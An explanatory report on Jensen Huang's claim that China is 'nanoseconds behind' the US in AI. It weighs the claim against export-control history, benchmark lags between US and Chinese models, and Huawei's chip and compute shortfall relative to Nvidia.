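# Jensen Huang's claim that China is "nanoseconds behind" the US in AI

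## What Huang said, and what he was answering

In September 2025 Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, said on a podcast that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States. He was arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its artificial intelligence (AI) chips to Chinese customers. Six weeks later he repeated the phrase to soften a newspaper quotation in which he predicted that China would win the AI race. Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, as Croucher reported in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (2026).

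A nanosecond is a billionth of a second, so the phrase cannot be a measurement. Huang could have meant that the gap is negligible, or only that it is much smaller than people suppose, and he did not say in what respect China was behind. How to read him on both points depends on the argument he was having at the time, which was about chips.

### AI chips and the rules on selling them

AI chips are processors that do the calculations for training and running AI models, and Nvidia is their leading designer. Developers link thousands of these chips to train a large model, so how fast the chips exchange data matters as well as how fast each one runs.

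Export controls are US rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules for chips. In October 2022 it restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. The aim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), was to keep the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's progress, including in defence and intelligence.

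The rules set thresholds, and Nvidia designed chips to fit just under them. Its A100 and H100 were over the limit, so it made the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 the bureau closed that gap by also counting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, roughly the processing power for its size. A month later Nvidia announced the H20, an H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which is better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

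In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, and sales to China stopped. In August it approved the chip in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that the US Constitution prohibits export taxes and that a statute bars the bureau from charging fees for export licences. By the end of the month some Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them, its executives told investors on the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The finance chief, Colette Kress, added that the government had not published a regulation for the 15% payment, Fortune (2025) reported.

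By then Huang had American permission to sell a weakened chip in China, but the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying it. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over the security of the H20, and officials urged companies to avoid the chip. The Congressional Research Service suggested that officials might be using the complaint to press for a better chip. In mid-September the same regulator told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The Financial Times first reported that the order covered all Nvidia AI chips, then withdrew the word "all", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

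### The BG2 exchange

That was the position on 26 September, when the technology and investment podcast BG2 released its interview with Huang. Late in the conversation, Brad Gerstner, one of the hosts, asked about China in a question that mostly argued Nvidia's side. According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), he said the United States had forced Nvidia out of a market it had dominated and left that market to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that designs its own AI chips. Huawei, he said, now had a three-year plan to overtake Nvidia. He went through the H20 ban, the 15% and the Chinese refusal, which he thought might be a reaction to offensive remarks from Americans. Then he asked where Nvidia and China stood, and what the United States should do to give itself the best chance of winning the AI race.

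Huang began with praise for the competition. China had hungry entrepreneurs from excellent science and engineering schools, a working week of nine to nine on six days, light regulation, and provinces that compete hard with one another. From there he moved to things he had heard people say about China, though he did not say who. One was that the Chinese could never build AI chips, which he said "just sounded insane". Another was that China can't manufacture; if there was one thing it could do, he replied, it was manufacture. And then there was the belief that China was years behind:

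> "Is it two years? Three years. Come on. They're nanoseconds behind us."

Gerstner repeated the word "nanoseconds," and Huang repeated the sentence and immediately concluded, "we've got to go compete." Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* quotes the same key words, so there is no real doubt about what he said.

Huang thought "two or three years" was a wild overestimate and retorted with a wild underestimate. He offered no test result, product comparison or date. His first two points, that China can design AI chips and that it manufactures very well, don't support the third, because a country can do both and still be three years behind. Huawei's Ascend chips do show that a Chinese company can design an AI chip, and the US government took them seriously enough to warn companies in May 2025 that using them would break American rules.

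Huang was comparing China ("they") with the US ("us"), but he didn't specify in that sentence what China is behind in. Hardware is the natural reading, because he had just been talking about chips and factories, and Gerstner had just brought up Huawei's plan to pass Nvidia. But Gerstner's question ended on the AI race as a whole, and much of Huang's answer was about engineers and entrepreneurs.

Journalists disagreed about whether Huang's remark referred to chips or AI. Luke James, in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China is 'nanoseconds behind' the US in chipmaking*, took it to be about hardware. Windows Central took it to be about China's AI. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says the US needs to 'go compete'* applied it to both "AI technology and chipmaking". These are very different claims. A Chinese laboratory could match an American model while running on smuggled, stockpiled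 or rented American chips, and its success would then be weak evidence about Chinese hardware.

### "China is going to win the AI race"

On 5 November 2025 Huang spoke to the Financial Times at its Future of AI Summit in London. President Trump had just reaffirmed the ban on Nvidia's newer chips, shortly after meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and a White House official had confirmed that the ban covered the B30A, a cut-down chip that Nvidia hoped to sell in China, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*.

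"China is going to win the AI race," he told the newspaper. He said Chinese energy subsidies made it cheap for local companies to run local alternatives to Nvidia's chips. "Power is free," Mediaite's *Nvidia Chief Makes Blunt Prediction on Who Will Win AI Race* quotes him as saying. He also said that American states were drafting rules that could add up to "50 new regulations", and that "cynicism" was holding the West back. CNBC could not independently verify the remark, according to its report carried in Newsio's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang softens his 'China will win the AI race' remark* (2025), but Huang never denied making it.

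Several hours after the story appeared, Nvidia posted a statement from Huang on X. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* quoted him as saying, "As I have long said, China is nanoseconds behind America in AI." He added that it was vital for America to win by "racing ahead and winning developers worldwide". Two days later, in Taiwan, he said he had only meant to point out how capable China was, The Edge Singapore reported.

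The two remarks are logically consistent, though many people read the second as a retreat. Its tone was softer, with a call to action replacing a flat prediction. But China could be "behind" now and still be "going to win" if it keeps moving faster. The reasons Huang gave the Financial Times were all about speed, and none was that China had already caught up. Starrs and Slabaugh (2025), in *Will China win the AI race?*, took him to hold both views, that China is slightly behind and well placed to overtake the US.

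Huang later supplied growth rates that show how this could work. He said that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30%. Suppose the Chinese industry starts at a tenth of the size of its rival, and the rival grows by 25% a year. The ratio between them improves by a factor of 2/1.25 = 1.6 each year, and 0.1 × 1.6⁵ is about 1.05. China begins hopelessly behind and draws level in five years. (The starting point is invented, growth in size is not growth in quality, and few industries double five years running. The example shows only that the two remarks are consistent. Whether either is true is another matter.)

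### Had he long said it?

Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks* reported that Huang had said many times that nanoseconds separated the two countries, but it gave no example. His earliest recorded use of the word "nanoseconds" seems to be in the BG2 interview, less than six weeks earlier.

Huang had made a similar claim before. On 30 April 2025, on a visit to Washington, he said, "China is right behind us. We're very, very close." That remark is ambiguous in the same way as the later one. Axios, citing CNBC, took it to be about AI models, while Fortune reported it alongside his warning about Huawei and its chips. Earlier in the year he had also called the assumption that China could not make AI chips "clearly wrong", as Lilly recalled in *NVIDIA CEO Warns U.S. Is 'Nanoseconds Away' From Losing The AI Race*, and this was the first belief he rejected on BG2.

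But Huang had also told CNBC in Paris on 12 June that "our technology is a generation ahead of theirs", in an interview preserved in Newsio's *Huawei 'has got China covered' if the U.S. doesn't participate* (2025). He warned in the same interview that Huawei would take the Chinese market if American companies stayed out. About a week before the Financial Times interview, he told Nvidia's conference in Washington that America could lose the race but that "we are well ahead today", according to Axios.

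"As I have long said" is therefore fair for Huang's general claim that China is close, which he had been making for at least six months. It leaves out that over the same six months he also called American technology a generation ahead, and America well ahead. His emphasis shifted a good deal, but he kept concluding that American companies should compete for Chinese customers.

### "Generations ahead"

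Huang gave his clearest account on 3 December 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Its president, John Hamre, asked him about the Financial Times remark and whether America was really losing. Huang joked that it had been a very good headline and complained that it left out "the disclaimer part". He then divided AI into five layers and compared the two countries on each, which he had not done on the podcast. The transcript is in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025).

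Huang put China ahead on energy and on the speed of building data centres. He worried that its public was much more ready than the American public to use AI. He gave the United States a lead of "call it, six months" in frontier models, which are among the most capable systems, but thought China was "way ahead" on open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He said of chips, "We are generations ahead," but told his audience not to be complacent, because chips are a manufacturing business and anyone who thinks China can't manufacture is missing something.

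In *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*, Paoli (2025) took "we" to mean Nvidia. Huang was comparing the two countries layer by layer, so "we" means the United States, though the difference between the two readings is small because Nvidia is the leading chip designer.

Nvidia's executives told investors in August that the company was keeping to an annual product schedule, so Huang's "several generations" comes to several years. That is at least the "two years? Three years" that he had laughed at in September. If "nanoseconds" was about the chips available at the time, Huang contradicted it ten weeks later, as he had in June.

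Huang's claim can be read more charitably in three ways. He may have meant that China is close in *models*, which fits the words "in AI" in the November statement. This can be checked by measuring how long Chinese developers take to match what American ones have done. Huang's own figure for that gap is six months, which is much less than three years but still substantial. He may have meant that China is close in *chips*, which can be checked by looking at how Chinese chips perform and how many of them Chinese factories can make. This reading fits the podcast conversation best, but it fits the rest of what he said that year worst. Or he may have meant that China can *catch up quickly*, whatever the gap is today, which fits best with the Financial Times interview and all his talk of speed. Testing that reading requires evidence on whether the gap is shrinking and how fast, because a comparison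 at a single point in time can't show either.

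## Model tests: how far Chinese AI trails

The claim that China is close in *models* is the easiest version of Huang's remark to check, because testers can put the same questions to American and Chinese models. Measuring the size of the gap is harder. One way is to subtract one country's best score from the other's on a given day. Another is to measure the lag between one country first reaching a level of performance and the other matching it. A gap of only a few points can still take most of a year to close.

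### Points and months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0. The first Chinese model to match that score was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which came out eight months later, on 7 April 2026, and scores 150.9.

When BG2 released its interview on 26 September 2025, the best Chinese model on the index was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which scored 144.8. That was 5.2 points, or 3.5%, below GPT-5. The gap was large relative to the pace of progress, since the American frontier rose by only 8% in the ten months after GPT-5.

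Converting the 5.2-point gap into months requires an estimate of how fast the frontier is advancing. Epoch AI estimates that it has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. At that rate, 5.2 points is about four and a half months (5.2/14 × 12). At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, it would be more than ten months. Chinese developers took longer than four and a half months to match GPT-5 because models improve in jumps, and none of them made a big enough jump that winter.

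Here is the same count for each American model that set a new record from September 2024 to March 2026, using Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026:

| US model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Jul 2025 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Jul 2025 | 3.8 |
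| o3 | Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | none yet | – | 5.9 and rising |

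The first five lags and the next five both average 6.5 months. The scores have margins of error of a couple of points, which could move some of these matches by weeks or more but are unlikely to hide a strong trend in either direction. Epoch AI's own estimate, based on data up to December 2025, is an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

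Snapshots of the same data vary much more. The gap was 5.2 points in late September 2025, 10.7 in late April 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and 5.2 again in July, after Kimi K3 came out. The April figure alone would have suggested that China was falling far behind, while extending the trend from April to July would have put it ahead by the end of the year.

### The US government's tests

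Four days after the podcast came out, the US government published its own comparison. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones through 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, summarized the results as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

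How far Chinese models trail depends on the subject. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8% on one set of competition maths problems and was half a point behind on a broad knowledge test. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it solved 40% against GPT-5's 73.5%. When every good model gets nine questions in ten right, a benchmark no longer shows which is better, and an average made up largely of such benchmarks will make any two countries look close.

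CAISI first published a headline estimate of a Chinese model's lag in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. It used a method from school examinations, in which the chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). Fitting this formula to all the results at once gives each model an ability score, on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 solves about 93% of the time a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. DeepSeek V4 scored level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

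DeepSeek's own technical report had put the model level with American models that were two months old, so the choice of tests changed the estimated gap by six months. CAISI's maths results were similar to DeepSeek's, but the model did badly on tests missing from DeepSeek's report. It scored 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5 on non-public abstract puzzles, and 44% against 78% on an unpublished exercise in translating software between programming languages. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known benchmarks, or it may simply have reported the tests that went well. CAISI's results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

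Epoch's index scores DeepSeek's model at 149.2, just below GPT-5, which matches CAISI's assessment. Another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, was released four days earlier and scores higher, at 151.0. American developers first passed that level in November 2025, so by this measure China trailed by five months in April.

### The case that China had caught up

There were decent reasons in late 2025 to think that China was closing in. DeepSeek-R1, the model that made the company famous, had come out that January, only five weeks after an American model first passed its score on Epoch AI's index. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models, which Huang called open-source, trailed the best models of any kind by three months on average, and many of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. CAISI saw "growing depth" in the Chinese industry, with more companies working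 at the domestic frontier. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. Epoch's figures don't support either estimate. Its longest lag since 2023 is 14 months, and no match in its table took less than three months.

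Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, went further in its 2026 edition and called the gap "effectively closed". As of March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7%, China Daily reported, and American and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025. The Index's previous edition took its comparison from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the 2.7% seems to be a difference in Arena scores too. These votes measure which answer people prefer, but most voters don't ask questions hard enough to separate the best models. Percentages also mean little on Arena's scale, because its zero is arbitrary. In July 2026 Kimi K3 scored 1,679 in Arena's votes on front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder. That is a lead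 of 2.9%, and the usual formula for these ratings predicts that Kimi K3 would win 57% of the votes between the two.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, also measures the gap between Chinese and US models as a percentage. The gap averaged 10 to 15% over the year to mid-2026 and fell to 6% in June, as ChinaTechNews reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released another model in September. China was plainly gaining on this measure. But the gap on Epoch's index was also 3% at the end of August, when the best Chinese model was at a level that American developers had passed in March.

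That model was Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026 and which persuaded many people that China had caught up with the US. One example is Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate that China trails by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. On one popular index, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and trailed only two newer American models.

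China's lag should be measured from the first American model to reach K3's level. On Epoch's scores, GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level on 5 March, more than four months before K3 came out. Measuring from the release of Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old at the time, would understate the lag. Zvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary Epoch score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

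The gap was also uneven. The Decoder reported that K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, an expert-level mathematics test, while some American models solved nearly 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test in which models attacked a simulated company network. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

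The best evidence that the lag is shrinking nonetheless comes from cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute ran 70 narrow cyber tests and found that leading open-weight models in 2026 performed like closed American models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The models behind the 2026 figure, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are both Chinese.

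### Errors in both directions

All these measurements compare publicly available models, but American laboratories sometimes have stronger ones they haven't released. The online exchange *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the gap at under two months when comparing Kimi K2.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, but at about six months when counting Mythos, a stronger model that Anthropic was already running internally in February 2026. The estimate assumes that Moonshot releases its models within a couple of weeks of finishing them, which is plausible for a company trying to win users, but outsiders can't check it. Counting unreleased models would also lengthen the lag Epoch measured, by an unknown amount.

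A subtler problem is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A distilled model's abilities are real, but a developer who relies on a stronger model's answers needs someone else to build that model first. Distillation can therefore keep the lag short, but it is a poor way to eliminate it.

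Distillation can also stop working. In November 2026 Z.ai missed the planned release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, instead. Tighter American limits on computing power threaten to prolong the delay. These are anonymous accounts of one delay, but if blocking access to American models' outputs can hold up a Chinese flagship, some of the earlier closeness depended on that access.

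The tests may also be unfair to China. CAISI belongs to the department that writes the export controls, and its first press release quoted a cabinet secretary celebrating. It did commit to its list of benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek V4's results, so it couldn't have used those results to choose them. But it gave a fifth of the total weight to a single cybersecurity benchmark, one of DeepSeek's worst, and none of the nine benchmarks included tasks in Chinese. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language work, but conceded that they are weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools.

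Capability scores also leave out price. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best model for 35% less. But by the following spring, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and Axios put Kimi K3's price at 40% below that of Opus 4.8.

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, as Huang said at CSIS. When he spoke on BG2, OpenAI's best open-weight model scored 140.7 on Epoch's index and Alibaba's scored 144.8. A company that wanted to run a model on its own machines could reasonably have said that America was behind. Usage is more relevant than any capability score to Huang's worry about "winning developers", and in the 30 days to early October 2026 a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

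### September 2025 and now

On the day of the podcast, the best Chinese model performed at a level that American developers had first passed five months earlier, in April. Chinese developers took eight months to match GPT-5, the best American model at the time. The fairest estimate of the gap between public models in September 2025 is therefore five to eight months, a range that includes the "six months" Huang gave that December.

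A year later, on 1 September 2026, the backward count put the lag at just under six months. The lag in general capability had therefore hardly changed, although the British tests show it shrinking by two or three months in cyber. Both countries have released newer models since, and the evidence from the autumn is mixed. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage fell to a record low, but Z.ai missed its deadline. The best estimate is still about half a year, though it is less clear than in the summer whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

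A half-year gap is longer than Huang's "nanoseconds," but he was closer to the truth about models than the people he was mocking, who put China two or three years behind.

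## Chips, factories and electricity: the hardware gap

If Huang meant that China was nanoseconds behind in chips, Huawei's management disagreed. Eight days before BG2 released the interview, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, presented the company's AI chip plans up to 2028. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) repeated a warning that mainland China would "lag behind in semiconductor manufacturing process nodes for a relatively long time". A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Huawei planned to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together.

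### Chip against chip

The speed of an AI chip depends mainly on how many calculations it can do per second and on its memory bandwidth, which is how fast it can fetch data. A chip with too little bandwidth sits idle while it waits for data.

In September 2025 Huawei's best chip was the Ascend 910C. A system of 384 of them delivers 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) when working with 16-bit numbers, or 0.78 per chip. That is about a third of what one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. The 910C's memory bandwidth was 3.2 terabytes per second, against 8 for Blackwell. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, delivers 0.99 petaflops, so after three years Huawei had still not matched its calculation speed. This suggests that the gap in chips was, if anything, longer than the "two or three years"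 estimate Huang mocked.

Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant for reading users' prompts, while the 950DT has faster memory and is meant for training models and generating answers. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process, the Ascend 950 reaches 1 petaflop, compared with 2 for Nvidia's H100. With 4-bit numbers it reaches 2 petaflops, compared with 13.5 for Nvidia's B300. The 950DT's memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, half the B300's. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei trails Nvidia by about four years.

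Huawei's new 950DT chip is slower than the older 910C at 16-bit work. Lockwood's reference page on the Ascend line lists the best version of the 950DT at 0.55 petaflops, about 30% less than the 910C. Huawei added support for shorter number formats but made the chip smaller, for reasons related to its factories.

Epoch AI guesses that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, half its guess of $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar, but the two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar. The Ascend could therefore be a reasonable purchase for work limited mainly by memory bandwidth, such as generating long answers.

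Huawei's hardware is less energy-efficient than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis found that in 2025 Huawei's 384-chip system used 2.5 times as much power per calculation as Nvidia's equivalent. The Atlas 350, the first card to use Huawei's 950PR chip, does 1.56 petaflops of 4-bit work on just under 600 watts. At that efficiency, Nvidia's B300 would need about 5 kilowatts for its own 4-bit output, but it draws about 1.4. The energy gap therefore seems to have grown, though 4-bit work is the comparison most favorable to the B300.

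### Linking more chips

In September 2025, Huawei's best evidence that it could compete with Nvidia was the CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 chips. Nvidia's NVL72 puts 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. CloudMatrix has over five times as many chips, each a third as fast, so it does almost twice as much calculation in total. It also has 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, but it fills 16 racks and uses 4.1 times the power. By September 2026, Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

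The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips. Xu claimed that it would have 56.8 times as many chips as the Nvidia system due in late 2026 and 6.7 times the computing power. Nvidia was then counting each of the two pieces of silicon in a package as a separate chip. If each package counts as one chip, Huawei needs 114 times as many chips for 6.7 times the computing power, so by Huawei's own figures one Nvidia package has the computing power of 17 Ascends. The SuperPoD also takes up 160 cabinets, while Nvidia's system is a single rack.

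Adding up the chips' speeds overstates what such a system can do, because the chips have to exchange data. Inside an Nvidia rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all of them are sending at once. Huawei can't build a network like that for thousands of chips, so it groups them into racks of 64, then pods of 1,024, and data crossing between groups shares links that can get congested. Nvidia's bandwidth per chip also falls ninefold once data leaves the rack. Work that splits into many small messages suits Huawei's design well, and Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well the SuperPoD performs when distant chips all send data at once.

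Software also matters, because most AI developers learned to program on Nvidia's CUDA platform, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip division, argued in an interview in ifeng's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026) that the software gap had narrowed greatly over the previous 18 months because leading laboratories now write more of their own low-level code. DeepSeek has since released tools that let the same program run on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, which gives his argument some support.

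### Why better chips are hard to make in China

A chip factory uses light to print circuits onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls stop China from buying them. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, uses older deep ultraviolet machines and gets fine lines by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure adds time and expense and can go wrong.

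This limits how many transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating) SMIC can fit on a chip. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million into a square millimetre. The process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030, because both companies will improve.

Huawei could compensate with bigger chips, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of chips of area A without any is e^(−DA). In an illustration from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, 18% of chips the size of those in the 910C (665 square millimetres) would work, and 35% of chips the size of those in the 950 (about 400 square millimetres). TSMC made many of the 910C's chips, which Huawei obtained by getting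 around the export controls. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, so Huawei probably made its chips smaller to get enough that work. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with three at TSMC for similar technology, according to Tom's Hardware.

Even so, SMIC's factories are not the tightest limit at the moment. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and thought that Ascend production needed at most 20,000. (Yu Chengdong, a Huawei executive, has said that China's advanced capacity can't supply both its phones and its AI chips, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026).)

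The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks abroad before American controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. This is probably why Huawei gave the 950PR slower memory. Huxiu, citing Reuters, reported that quoted prices for the 950DT rose 20 to 50% in two months in 2026, mainly because HBM had become more expensive.

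### How much compute each side adds

The computing power available for AI, or compute, grows each year by the number of new chips times the performance of each. Epoch AI measures performance in H100-equivalents, so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as 0.5.

For 2026 it estimates that Huawei will make 750,000 of the 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the older 910C. The 950 counts as about 0.51 of an H100 and the 910C as 0.79:

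1,070,000 × 0.51 + 430,000 × 0.79 ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

Nvidia will probably ship 5.9 million chips with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, or 3.9 H100s per chip on average. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, but they add less than 4% as much computing power.

Estimates of Huawei's production vary a good deal. The Decoder reported SemiAnalysis's figures of 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. For 2026, Bloomberg's sources expected about 600,000 of the 910C and up to 1.6 million "dies" across the whole line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each of these chips contains two for calculation, so 1.6 million dies make only 800,000 chips. Here is how the answer changes:

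| Huawei's production in 2026 | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only chips with Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 | 0.12 million | 0.5% |
| Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies | 800,000 | 0.57 million | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI's central estimate | 1.5 million | 0.88 million | 3.8% |
| Double the central estimate | 3 million | 1.76 million | 7.7% |

Epoch AI's range for Huawei's share goes up to 6%. Huawei would have to make 39 million chips, in the same mix, to match Nvidia. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, also make AI chips, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production, so including them raises the central estimate only to about 5%. These shares are only a rough guide to the two countries' compute, because Nvidia sells to customers all over the world and other American companies also design AI chips.

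The gap is not small under any plausible production figure. The comparison leaves out software, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, and memory bandwidth, where Huawei is somewhat closer.

### Nvidia chips in Chinese hands

Chinese developers also use chips that China didn't make. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If they were all H100s, each drawing about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, there would be just over a million of them. That is more than Huawei's whole output for 2026 in H100-equivalents. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, so the true total in H100-equivalents could be higher.

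Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then on to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, so the gap alone proves little. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers cost that much. Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade is worth $11 billion or more in 2026.

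This is good evidence of large-scale diversion, the movement of restricted chips to buyers not allowed to have them. It is weaker evidence for the figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which also rests on private sources, and SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data to subscribers. Licensed sales could explain some of the trade, but probably not much. According to Huxiu, Nvidia's permitted sales of the H200, an older chip, brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

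Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, which China's customs data would not show. They can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Some of these routes may be closing. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

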